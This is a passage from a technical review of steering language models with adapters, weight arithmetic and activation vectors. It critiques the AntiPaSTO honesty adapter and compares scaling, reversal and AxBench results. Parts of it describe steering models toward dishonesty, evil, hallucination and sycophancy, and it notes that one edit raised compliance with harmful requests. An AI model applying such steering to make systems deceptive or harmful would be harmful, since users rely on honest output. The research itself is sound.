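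To detect off-target effects, Clark added control questions about mathematics and arbitrary preferences, such as whether the model prefers blue or red. Honesty steering should not change these answers.

Steering F1 combines the results into one number. It starts with the net number of correct flips:

net = max(0, correct flips − wrong flips)

Precision is P = net/(net + control flips), and recall is R = net/(number of honesty questions). The metric is then

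Steering F1 = 100 × 2PR/(P + R) × a probability factor

A method that changes nothing scores 0, as does one that makes at least as many wrong flips as correct ones. The score weights flips on honesty questions by the unsteered model's confidence, so reversing a high-confidence answer counts more than reversing a low-confidence one.

The last factor is harder to interpret, but its values look like the share of probability that remains on "Yes" and "No", which would make it a check on coherence. The January version describes it as a measure of how much probability steering moves, yet activation addition gets 0.99 out of 1 on a model where it flips no answers.

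On Gemma 3 1B, the adapter scored 31.2, against 13.0 for engineered prompts, 4.5 for simple prompts such as "You are honest" and 0.0 for activation addition. The paper's headline claim of a 6.9-fold advantage over prompting is relative to the simple prompts, and the advantage over engineered prompts is 2.4-fold.

The raw flip rates behind three of these scores are more informative:

| Method on Gemma 3 1B | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Control flips | Steering F1 |
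|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AntiPaSTO* | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% | 31.2 |
| Simple prompts | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 4.5 |
| Activation addition | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The adapter reversed about three in ten answers on honesty questions, nearly always in the intended direction. This is impressive given that its training data was 800 template sentences with no dilemmas in them. But it also reversed almost half the answers that should have stayed the same.

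Steering F1 penalises these control flips only mildly. With the unweighted rates, P = 28/75 = 0.37 and R = 0.28, which gives a score of 32 before the probability factor. If the adapter had flipped no control answers, the score would have been 44, so flipping 47% of them lowered it by 12 points.

Without the confidence weighting, the same calculation gives simple prompts a score of 14, and the adapter's advantage falls from 6.9-fold to about 2.2-fold. Clark justifies the weighting on the grounds that the prompts mostly flipped answers the model was undecided about, which are easy to change. The conclusion still depends on whether a reader cares about how many answers changed or how firm those answers were.

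### What the ablations show

Clark removed or replaced one component at a time on Gemma 3 1B, usually with three random seeds:

| Version | Steering F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.4 ± 5.5 |
| Fixed input directions, no rotation | 0.2 (two seeds) |
| LoRA in place of the adapter | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| Random choice of directions to rotate | 1.8 ± 1.7 |
| No cap on next-token changes | 5.2 ± 3.8 |
| Random subspace in the loss | 8.3 ± 7.6 |
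| No change to the strengths in S | 10.7 ± 7.3 |
| No weighting of dimensions in the loss | 14.2 ± 6.4 |
| No order penalty | 17.5 |

The full method scored about ten points lower here than in the main test on the same model, so these figures should only be compared with each other. The rotation, the choice of directions and the cap all appear to be essential, but removing the order penalty lowers the score by only 3.9 points, which is less than the standard deviation between seeds. The order penalty is the part of the loss that most directly concerns ordered control, yet it contributes little to the measured result. However, Steering F1 counts flipped answers and isn't designed to detect whether behaviour changes in order.

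Clark reads the LoRA result as evidence that low-rank weight edits are fundamentally unsuited to bidirectional steering. The project also tried several methods related to LoRA, with different ranks and learning rates and with separate adapters for the two directions. All of them either learned nothing or lowered the loss without steering.

The ablation table suggests a narrower explanation, that LoRA may have failed for lack of a good starting point. With random directions, the rotating adapter scored only 1.8, almost as badly as an ordinary LoRA adapter, which also starts from random directions. It is hard to blame weight edits in general, because *AntiPaSTO* itself edits weights. The failure was also specific to this loss, since other projects have scaled and inverted LoRA adapters trained in other ways.

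Other approaches failed for clearer reasons. Preference losses such as DPO made the output collapse when applied directly to hidden states, because nothing kept the text coherent. Learning only the strengths in S improved results somewhat in early experiments but couldn't turn the signal towards the honesty axis. Choosing layers and directions by gradient either ran out of memory on large models or did no better than the simple scores.

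### Results on other models

The results vary widely between models, and not in proportion to size:

| Model | F1, *AntiPaSTO* | F1, simple prompts | Control flips, *AntiPaSTO* | Control flips, simple prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 47.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 17.0% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B* | 43.9 | 17.2 | 67.9% | 30.6% |
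| Qwen3 0.6B | 11.2 | 0.0 | 20.3% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | 19.2% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 14B* | 25.7 | 0.0 | 45.3% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B* | 9.4 | 19.9 | 50.6% | 34.2% |

The asterisks mark the best results of exploratory runs. Clark says most random seeds failed on these models, and the same settings could succeed with one seed and fail with another. Picking the best run after seeing the scores favours the adapter, because the simple prompts had no comparable search. The 43.9 on Gemma 3 12B shows that a good adapter exists for that model, but a single adapter trained with the same settings would probably score much lower.

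Even with this advantage, the adapter did worse than simple prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Clark couldn't explain why, but notes that the adapter worked on a larger Gemma model. Prompts also did better, by 10.8 to 1.8, on a version of OLMo 3 that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

Activation addition scored 6.1 on Qwen3 4B, which contradicts the January version's claim that it failed on every model, with scores of at most 0.9. Its score was more than double that of simple prompts and not far below the adapter's 9.3. It also flipped fewer control answers than the adapter (11.1% against 19.2%). The standard deviation between seeds is typically 5 to 7 points, so the adapter's lead on this model may be due to chance.

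The prompts were more precise than the adapter on six of the eight models in the table, where they flipped fewer of the control answers. On the two 4-billion-parameter models, the prompts flipped far more of them than the adapter did.

### Is the effect specific to honesty?

Flips are a crude measure of off-target effects, because a preference between blue and red may be close to a coin toss and reverse after a slight push. Average scores avoid this problem. Clark reports them for OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model trained to reason before it answers:

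| Questions | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Arbitrary preferences | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

All three averages rise with the coefficient, as ordered and bidirectional control requires. But mathematics moves slightly more than honesty, and arbitrary preferences move twice as much. An intervention specific to honesty would barely change the other two averages. The adapter may be changing something more general about how the model answers forced-choice questions, which shifts the honesty average as a side effect.

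Clark's stated aim is to change strategic deception about moral matters and leave trivial preferences alone, so the control results on both OLMo and Gemma 3 1B count against the method. The adapter may still have partly captured honesty, because a person who becomes dishonest might also give wrong answers to arithmetic questions, and Clark grants that such a person might lie about a favourite colour.

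The same general pattern also complicates the claim that the adapter can steer in both directions on models that refuse or resist a prompt to be dishonest. The conference abstract reports only "preliminary evidence" for this.

### A monotonic example that isn't monotonic

The paper's appendix includes a sample from OLMo-3-7B-Think, in which the user is late for work after a night of partying and considers telling the boss a white lie. A higher score means that the model is more in favour of the lie. According to the paper, the adapter produces "smooth, monotonic score changes across coefficients". The scores are:

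| Setting | Adapter | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Towards honesty | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| Neutral | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| Towards dishonesty | 1.000 | 0.375 |

Steering with the adapter in either direction makes the model more willing to lie, and steering towards honesty has the larger effect, so the control is neither ordered nor bidirectional. The prompts also fail because both reduce the score, although the honest prompt reduces it more than the dishonest one. The model recommends the lie in all six cases.

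Clark says that the example shows subtler effects than the averages do and calls it a clean demonstration of moving between coefficients. But the coefficient works badly on this prompt. One such example doesn't overturn the average honesty score, which did rise in order on this model, but an average can hide prompts like this one.

The evidence for ordered control is weak because the tests cover only the three coefficients used in training.

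### Variance, calibration and cost

Clark lists variation between seeds among the main limitations. The standard deviation is 5 to 7 points, which is larger than the score itself on some models, so an operator may have to train several adapters and discard the poor ones.

Some seeds also produce adapters that steer more easily in one direction than the other. Over 500 runs, only 8% of questions resisted steering in the same direction across seeds. Clark takes this as good news because it suggests that the resistance comes from where training starts, not from fixed values in the model. The exception is the Qwen3 family, which on average moved more easily towards dishonesty. Clark considers the variance an engineering problem that better initialisation could solve, but the paper doesn't demonstrate a solution.

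Variation this large also weakens some of the paper's secondary findings. Clark compared OLMo 3 models at successive stages of training and found that those trained for safety were harder to steer than those trained for reasoning. The scores ranged from 0.0 to 6.4, so much of the difference could be noise.

The operator also has to repeat the sign check after every run. Someone who skipped it and assumed that α = 1 meant honest might make the model more dishonest.

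Training an adapter takes about an hour on one A100 graphics processor for a 4-billion-parameter model, whereas activation addition takes seconds. Each new axis needs its own adapter. Clark considers this amount of training reasonable compared with full fine-tuning, and suspects that a simpler version with fewer components would work.

The January version tested only honesty. Clark reports in the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that the method beat the baselines on five of six value axes. The title also changed, from steering "moral reasoning" to steering "honesty", which is closer to the behaviour trained in the main experiment.

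## Can an ordinary adapter be scaled or reversed after training?

Clark designed a rotating adapter after ordinary low-rank adapters failed under *AntiPaSTO*'s loss. But other researchers have trained ordinary adapters only at full strength, then multiplied them by a coefficient to get smooth control over style and personality. This control is most dependable between two trained endpoints. Reversing a single adapter is riskier because a negative coefficient moves the weights into a region not reached during training.

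### Arithmetic with fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights from θ₀ to θ₁. Researchers call the difference, τ = θ₁ − θ₀, a task vector. In 2023, Ilharco and colleagues showed that simple arithmetic on such differences has predictable effects on behaviour, a practice now known as task arithmetic. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, list three operations. Adding τ to a model brings out the fine-tuned behaviour, subtracting τ suppresses it, and adding two different task vectors combines two behaviours. With a coefficient, the edited weights are

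θ(α) = θ₀ + ατ

so α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 the fine-tuned one.

For a low-rank adapter, τ consists of the product BA for each matrix that the adapter changes, and α has to multiply that product. Multiplying both B and A by α gives α²BA instead. Flipping the signs of both factors does not reverse the adapter, because (−B)(−A) = BA.

An ordinary adapter, like a vector trained at a single strength, is trained only at α = 1, so the loss does not ensure that larger coefficients produce stronger effects.

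### Why −α is not the exact opposite of α

Take two linear layers, one on top of the other, with weights W₁ and W₂. Fine-tuning changes them by Δ₁ and Δ₂. With the changes scaled by α, the output for a hidden state h is

(W₂ + αΔ₂)(W₁ + αΔ₁)h = W₂W₁h + α(Δ₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁)h + α²Δ₂Δ₁h

Changing the sign of α flips the sign of the middle term but not the last. The last term arises because the second layer's edit acts on output that the first layer's edit has already altered. Adding a fixed vector between the two layers produces no such term, since W₂(W₁h + αv) = W₂W₁h + αW₂v.

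With single numbers in place of matrices, let h, W₁ and W₂ all be 1 and both changes be 0.5. The output is then (1 + 0.5α)². Suppose it is the honest token's lead over the dishonest one:

| α | Output | Output without the α² term |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | −3 |
| −3 | 0.25 | −2 |
| −2 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |

A coefficient of 1 raises the honest token's lead over the dishonest token by 1.25, while −1 lowers it by only 0.75. Below −2, a more negative coefficient makes the model more honest again, and at −4 its output is the same as without any edit. The lead never falls below zero, so no negative coefficient in this example makes the dishonest token more likely than the honest one.

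The smaller the weight change, the further α can move from zero before this happens. If each change were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the shift would be 0.1α + 0.0025α², and the turning point would be at α = −20. Small fine-tunes therefore scale almost linearly over a wide range of coefficients.

A real transformer has many more layers, so higher powers of α appear. Attention also adds powers of α, because it multiplies two sets of numbers computed from the hidden states (queries and keys), and an adapter may change the weights that produce both.

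### Interpolating between two trained ends

Training a second model at the other end of the axis avoids the negative coefficients. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, did this for five attributes of style: simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. For each attribute they trained two LoRA adapters on Llama 2 7B, using texts from opposite extremes. The simple model learned from short children's stories, for example, and the complex one from chapters of novels. If τ₊ and τ₋ are the two weight changes, the interpolated model is

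θ(α) = θ₀ + ατ₊ + (1 − α)τ₋

Here α = 0 gives one trained model and α = 1 gives the other. The unmodified model may not lie on the line between them.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also fine-tuned models on mixed data to find out what intermediate settings should produce. For α = 0.3, for example, they trained a model on 30% formal and 70% informal documents. They then had every model continue 1,000 story prompts and used a classifier to score the continuations from 0 to 1. Averaged over the five attributes, the interpolated models' scores differed from those of the models trained on mixtures by 0.051. Two competing methods, which combine the next-token scores of several models, differed by 0.109 and 0.152. The interpolated models' error was only 0.006 on formality and was largest on humour, where one competing method did better.

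Scores rose smoothly with α for all five attributes. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose almost linearly, while sentiment and humour flattened out near the ends of the range. But the classifiers were trained on held-out parts of the same datasets as the adapters. A high simplicity score therefore means that a text resembles the children's stories more than the novels, and this resemblance can reflect subject matter as well as difficulty.

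For many attributes, scores kept changing predictably when α went outside the range 0 to 1, until it reached about −1 or 2. Beyond those values, scores changed erratically, perplexity rose steeply and the text became less varied. At α = 2, the weights are θ₀ + 2τ₊ − τ₋, so the edit doubles one adapter and subtracts the other.

The same approach can control several attributes at once by averaging their interpolated weights. Raising one attribute's α still raised that attribute's score, usually with little effect on the others. But with five equally weighted attributes, averaging reduces each pair of adapters to a fifth of its strength.

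### Contrastive weight steering

The interpolation formula splits into a fixed part and a part that depends on α:

θ(α) = θ₀ + ½(τ₊ + τ₋) + (α − ½)(τ₊ − τ₋)

The fixed part contains whatever the two fine-tunes have in common. If both sets of training texts are stories, both adapters learn to write stories, and that change stays in the model at every α. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger proposed in November 2025, drops the common part. It fine-tunes a model briefly towards a behaviour and, separately, towards its opposite, and uses only the difference:

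θ(α) = θ₀ + α(τ₊ − τ₋)

This is the weight-space counterpart of a difference-in-means vector, and α = 0 now gives the unmodified model.

Suppose all the training answers are short, and each fine-tune moves the model 3 units towards brevity. One also moves it 2 units towards sycophancy and the other 2 units away from it:

| Edit | Change in brevity | Change in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Add τ₊ | 3 | 2 |
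| Subtract τ₊ | −3 | −2 |
| Add τ₊ − τ₋ at α = 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Add τ₊ − τ₋ at α = −0.5 | 0 | −2 |

Subtracting the sycophantic fine-tune makes the model less sycophantic but also long-winded. Adding or subtracting the difference between the two fine-tunes doesn't affect length, as long as the shared change is the same in both and the α² terms are small.

Perin and colleagues compared contrastive weight steering with ordinary task vectors and activation steering on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The activation vectors were differences in mean activations, averaged over the answer tokens. The researchers tested three traits (evil, hallucination and sycophancy), and a model judge scored each from 0 to 100. For each method, they reported the setting with the strongest effect among those that kept coherence at 70 or above.

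When the aim was to increase a trait, contrastive weight steering scored an average of 89 across the six combinations of model and trait, compared with 81 for a single task vector and 55 for activation steering. Much of the gap between contrastive weight steering and activation steering comes from the evil trait. Activation steering raised evil from 0 to only 14 on Llama and 9 on Qwen, while contrastive weight steering reached 91 and 66. For sycophancy, activation steering scored 64 on Llama and contrastive weight steering 87, but the two were nearly level on Qwen, at 90 and 91.

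For lowering a trait, the researchers began from a setting in which the unedited models already showed it strongly, and here lower scores are better:

| Model and trait | Unedited | Activation steering | Single task vector | Contrastive weight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 24.9 |
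| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 0.0 |

The single task vector did better than contrastive weight steering in three of the six tests that increased a trait, but in none of the four comparisons above. This is consistent with the second fine-tune helping mainly in the direction the first one didn't learn. An operator who needs both directions therefore has a good reason to run two fine-tunes.

Increasing a trait with contrastive weight steering lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 3 for activation steering. The losses were concentrated in a few cases. Steering Llama towards sycophancy did not lower accuracy, but steering it towards hallucination cut accuracy from 77% to 36%, and steering it away from hallucination cut accuracy to 0.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only about 4 or 5 points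 in either direction.

Mathematical accuracy fell at both signs of the coefficient α, whereas an effect that reversed with α would have raised it at one of them. Harm at both signs is typical of the even terms in α, although a model that learned to decline uncertain questions could also have stopped answering mathematics problems because it was uncertain. The coherence threshold of 70 did not exclude these settings, so an operator needs to check abilities separately.

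These tests compare one chosen strength per method and direction. They show that subtraction can suppress a trait, but they don't show the effects of intermediate strengths.

### Personality adapters that run backwards

*Persona Cartography* (2026) applies weight arithmetic to the Big Five personality traits on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained one adapter to amplify each trait and another to suppress it. Each adapter moved its trait "largely monotonically with scale", and the effects of adapters for different traits roughly added together when the adapters were combined. At moderate strengths, the models kept their scores on capability tests.

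The project tested reversal directly on Gemma 3 27B, which becomes increasingly frustrated when it faces an impossible puzzle over several turns. An adapter trained to amplify neuroticism increased the frustration, and multiplying that adapter by −1 reduced the frustration about as well as an adapter trained to suppress neuroticism. Reversing the suppressing adapter had much the same effect as using the amplifying one.

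The training data probably contributed to this symmetry. For each trait, a separate teacher model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers, and the adapter learned from these pairs through DPO. Further fine-tuning used texts in which the model reflected on its own character or talked to itself. In an earlier version, the model under training wrote the rejected answers. Having the teacher write both gave a cleaner direction and made it easier for amplifiers and suppressors to push a trait in opposite directions. When different models write the two sides, the answers also differ in writing style, and both the amplifier and the suppressor learn the teacher's style, a shared change like the brevity in the example above.

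Even with the improved pipeline, the adapters still share some change. The researchers trained a control adapter with instructions not to vary any of the five traits. It still changed how often Llama 3.1 8B apologised after a user wrongly corrected it, by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Subtracting each suppressor from its amplifier should remove much of this shared change, by the same reasoning as in contrastive weight steering.

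Changing a trait can also have effects that its name doesn't suggest. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply more often with harmful requests, perhaps because the definition of agreeableness included concern for others as well as compliance. With one adapter for each of the five traits, Llama also became much more likely to lose accuracy on MMLU once the strengths added up to about 2, though this threshold was higher for larger models.

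### When a weight edit behaves like a vector

In the earlier two-entry example, an adapter moved the state p up and the state q down at the same coefficient. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured how often trained adapters behave in this way. They split what an adapter adds at a matrix into two parts:

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

Here z is the hidden state that the matrix receives, and μ is the average of z over many inputs. The first part is the same vector for every input, and the second varies. For p and q, the adapter's shifts at α = 1 were 2 and −1. The shared part is their mean, 0.5, whose square is only 10% of the average squared shift.

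The shared part is far larger in trained adapters. Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models, for 17 tasks with right answers and 9 behaviours, such as replying in a particular language or persona. They compared the final hidden states of each layer with and without the adapter. The shared part accounted for 83% of the change's average squared size on the tasks and 71% on the behaviours.

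Those percentages alone prove little, because the hidden states of similar inputs have a lot in common before any training. The researchers found that even an adapter with random weights moves different inputs in similar directions. On the tasks, its shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with their own mean, compared with 0.91 for a trained adapter. On the behaviours, the figures were 0.66 for the random adapter and 0.84 for the trained one.

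Replacing each adapter with its shared part, one constant vector per matrix, gives more convincing evidence. This kept 85% of the adapter's gain on the tasks and 86% on the behaviours. Removing the shared part instead kept 61% of the gain on the tasks, but only 33% on the four behaviours that require the same trait on every input, which are the kind people usually want to steer. The percentages need not add up to 100, because either part can sometimes produce the same answer.

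This helps explain why scaling and reversing adapters often works. If ΔWμ produces most of the effect, then αΔW acts at each matrix much like a steering vector with coefficient α, and a negative coefficient pushes nearly all inputs the other way. But μ changes with α, because the edits in earlier layers alter the hidden states that reach later ones. This is how the α² term arose in the two-layer calculation. Gröger and colleagues tested adapters only at full strength (α = 1), so their results are weaker evidence about larger values such as α = 3.

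They also found that an adapter active only while the model read the input kept 83% of its gain, compared with 12% for one active only while the model wrote its answer. This fits the results of Bao and colleagues, who steered models by changing a few tokens of the prompt and none of the response.

Perin and colleagues went in the other direction and turned an activation vector into a weight edit, without any fine-tuning. For a matrix W with singular values σᵢ and input directions vᵢ, their edit is

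ΔW = s wᵀ, where w = Σ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢvᵢ

Here s is a difference-in-means vector scaled to length one. The edit always shifts the state along s, by an amount whose size and sign depend on w·z. The signs of w's entries make w·μ positive, so the average input moves towards the behaviour when α is positive. An input unlike the average can still move away from it. For example, if w = (2, −1), the state (1, −1) shifts by 3α along s, while (0.2, 1) shifts by −0.6α.

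The edit has the same overall size as W, because the squared entries of w add up to the sum of the σᵢ². Setting α to 0.1 therefore always makes a change one tenth as large as the original weights, so α is more comparable across layers than the length of an arbitrary vector. In the six tests that increased a trait, this edit averaged 85, compared with 55 for activation steering, and lowered mathematical accuracy by 2 points. Both methods start from differences in means, so how the direction is applied evidently matters a great deal. However, the edit's inventors made this comparison themselves.

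### What an activation edit cannot copy

A constant vector reproduces most of a typical adapter's effect, but some weight changes have no equivalent in the activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives the conditions under which an equivalent exists. In the feed-forward block of most current models, two matrices take the hidden state as input, and a third, W_d, maps the result m back to the residual stream. For small changes, shifting the block's input can imitate changes to the first two matrices, but it misses the term (ΔW_d)m, which comes from changing W_d. An edit after the block can include this term, and an edit after the block's output has rejoined the residual stream can also cover changes in attention.

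That last location has a drawback of its own. The residual stream holds the sum x + F(x), where x is what entered the block and F(x) is what the block computed. Fine-tuning the block can change F(x) and leave x alone, while a linear edit to the stream changes both together. Let x be a single number and F(x) equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Three edits that agree at x = 2 then disagree at x = −2:

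| Edit | Result for x = 2 | Result for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2 |
| Double F(x) in the weights | 6 | −2 |
| Multiply the sum by 1.5 | 6 | −3 |
| Add a vector of 2 | 6 | 0 |

Only the weight edit leaves the second input unchanged. But real hidden states have thousands of entries, so x and F(x) often lie in different directions, and an activation edit may be able to separate them.

The same project also trained an adapter on the weights together with one on the activations. The two learned almost the same shift unless the researchers forced the shifts to be perpendicular. So gradient descent tends to find the same solution in either place, which is further evidence that the two kinds of edit overlap in practice.

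### Turning an adapter into a vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use calculus to convert a trained adapter into a steering vector. They write the hidden state at some layer as a function of the adapter's coefficient, h(x, α), where x is the prompt. Near α = 0, this function is approximately a straight line:

h(x, α) ≈ h(x, 0) + α h′(x, 0)

The slope h′(x, 0) is the direction in which the hidden state begins to move as someone turns the adapter up from zero. It differs between prompts, so the method averages it over many of them:

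v = average over prompts of h′(x, 0)

The result is an ordinary steering vector for that layer.

The first thing this conversion loses is curvature, meaning the terms in α² and higher powers. In the two-layer table, the vector would produce the right-hand column, with an error of 0.25α², so doubling α quadruples the error. Kunda and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a whole transformer, where the error is at most α²/2 times a measure of how sharply the hidden state curves between 0 and α.

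The averaging also discards differences between prompts. For the adapter that moved p by 2 and q by −1, the resulting vector moves both by 0.5. It no longer pushes q in the wrong direction, but it moves p only a quarter as far as the adapter did.

Losing curvature doesn't always harm control. The values in the right-hand column of the table are in perfect order and symmetric for positive and negative α, while the adapter's output reverses direction at α = −2. The vector's shift stays proportional to α at the layer where it is added, so only the layers above can disturb the order. But the curved part of an adapter's effect may help it work, since the weights were trained for their full effect at α = 1.

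The experiments suggest that the loss in strength is large. Kunda and colleagues trained adapters for three styles of writing: laboured analogies, bullet points and archaic language. Each had about 10,000 training examples written by GPT-5.5. They applied every combination of the three styles to three models and had classifiers check whether each requested style was present:

| Intervention | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
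|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters, added together | 74.2% | 94.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |
| Vectors from the adapters, one layer | 20.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| Contrastive activation addition, one layer | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |

The vectors kept a little over half of the adapters' average rate. Besides the approximation, part of the loss comes from using the vectors in just one layer, while the adapters acted in every layer. The advantage over contrastive activation addition was much larger on Qwen2.5-VL-3B than on the other two models.

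Kunda and colleagues also added correction terms to the combined adapters and penalised curvature to make the approximation more accurate, which raised the vectors' average to 46.4%. The corrections are multiplied by the product of two or more coefficients, so they are zero when only one adapter is active and can't make the response to a single coefficient more linear. Penalising curvature while training each adapter could do that, and the researchers suggest it as future work. They tested each style only at strengths of 0 and 1, so the experiment provides no evidence that reversal or extrapolation works.

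### Why LoRA failed under *AntiPaSTO*'s loss

The persona adapters are strong evidence against Clark's conclusion that low-rank weight edits don't suit bidirectional control. They used the same kind of edit and worked in both directions, but nearly everything else about their training was different:

| | Adapters that scaled or reversed well | LoRA in *AntiPaSTO* |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Complete texts that show the behaviour | 800 pairs of prompts without answers |
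| Main quantity in the loss | Probability of the texts | Gap between two prompts' hidden states |
| Coefficients in training | 1 | −1, 0 and 1 |
| Source of the opposite behaviour | A second adapter, or a minus sign | The same adapter, because the loss requires it |
| Test | Style or traits in written answers | Yes-or-no answers to moral dilemmas |

The second row may matter most. At a single matrix, an adapter changes the gap between the honest and dishonest prompts by

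α[ΔWz₊ − ΔWz₋] = αΔW(z₊ − z₋)

The shared part, ΔWμ, cancels in the loss, just as a fixed vector does, so the loss directly trains only the part that depends on the input. In tests by Gröger and colleagues, the shared part produced most of the adapter's effect on traits, and the input-dependent part alone kept only a third of the gain.

The formula also shows that a low-rank adapter can easily satisfy the main term of the loss. Replacing α with −α automatically reverses the change in the gap, so A only has to detect the difference between the two persona words and B only has to write along the honesty axis. Such an adapter may do nothing to a prompt that contains neither word. This matches one of the two failures Clark observed, in which the loss fell but behaviour didn't change.

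This explanation is a conjecture, and it has to account for why the rotating adapter steered some models even though it was trained with the same loss. A possible reason is that the rotation acts on directions along which the model's inputs already vary strongly. It can't easily respond to the persona words alone, so its effect is more likely to spread to neutral prompts. LoRA can use any direction, including one that is active only on the training template.

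The tests also differ in difficulty. Bullet points and archaic language are surface features that a classifier can recognise in a sentence or two, whereas Clark's adapter had to reverse a model's judgement on dilemmas unlike its training data. A fairer comparison would be to train an ordinary LoRA adapter on complete honest and dishonest answers, scale it to −1 and 1, and score it on the same dilemmas. This would require the labelled answers that Clark set out to avoid.

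## Do trained interventions steer better than activation addition?

Trained interventions steer better than activation addition in most direct comparisons, often by a wide margin. But a badly set-up training run can produce a vector that steers worse than a difference-in-means vector, and a good prompt still beats most trained interventions on larger models. Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, AxBench, so these conclusions depend partly on how it scores steering.

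### How AxBench scores an answer

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) takes short descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos", and uses each one as a concept to steer towards. It has four subsets of 500 concepts, one for each of two layers in Google's Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini writes 72 answers that include it. The model to be steered writes 72 ordinary answers to other instructions.

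To test an intervention, the researchers apply it to ten new instructions at each of 14 coefficients. A language model then rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The total is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

total = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

Suppose the instruction asks which herbs one can dry, and the concept is apple trees:

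| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists herbs and works in apple trees throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Lists herbs and mentions an orchard once | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Lists herbs only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.0 |
| Repeats "apple blossom" over and over | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.0 |

A model scores zero if it is steered too little or too much. The lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer rated 1 on every scale, so an average of 0.3 means that at least 70% of the answers were rated 0 on at least one scale.

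Five of the ten instructions serve to choose the best coefficient for each concept, and the other five produce the reported score.

### What training adds

The later RePS paper, which has the same lead author, tested trained interventions on the same four subsets and on two larger Gemma 3 models. Wu and colleagues took the difference-in-means and Gemma 2 prompting scores from the AxBench paper:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
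|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
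| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

Averaged over the four Gemma 2 subsets, the difference in means scores 0.24, a vector trained with the language-modelling loss scores 0.65, and a RePS vector scores 0.72. All three methods add a single vector at one layer, so most of the gain comes from finding that vector by gradient descent, and the RePS loss adds comparatively little.

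But training does not guarantee this gain. BiPO's vectors, which Wu and her co-authors trained only at a coefficient of 1, scored below the difference in means on three of the four subsets and slightly above it on the fourth. In the AxBench paper, a vector trained with the language-modelling loss at constant strength averaged only 0.026, while ReFT-r1, a trained vector introduced in the same paper, averaged 0.543. During training, ReFT-r1's strength depends on how far the text's hidden states already point along the vector. At test time, it works like any other vector in activation addition.

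The vectors that averaged 0.026, 0.543 and 0.65 were all trained with a language-modelling loss, although ReFT-r1 adds a small penalty. The differences between these averages are much larger than the gap between language modelling and RePS. The strength used in training and the search for good settings evidently matter more than the choice between those two objectives.

A direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at producing it. In AxBench, the difference in means was one of the best detectors, scoring 0.942 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). ReFT-r1 detected concepts about equally well (0.938) but steered more than twice as well. The personality experiments showed the same gap between detection and steering.

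Wu et al. did not test the difference in means on Gemma 3, so the table can't show whether training keeps its advantage over that method at 27 billion parameters. The table does show that prompting overtakes trained interventions as models grow. Trained interventions score higher than prompting on the 2B model, but on the 27B model the best one scores 0.28 lower.

### What rank adds

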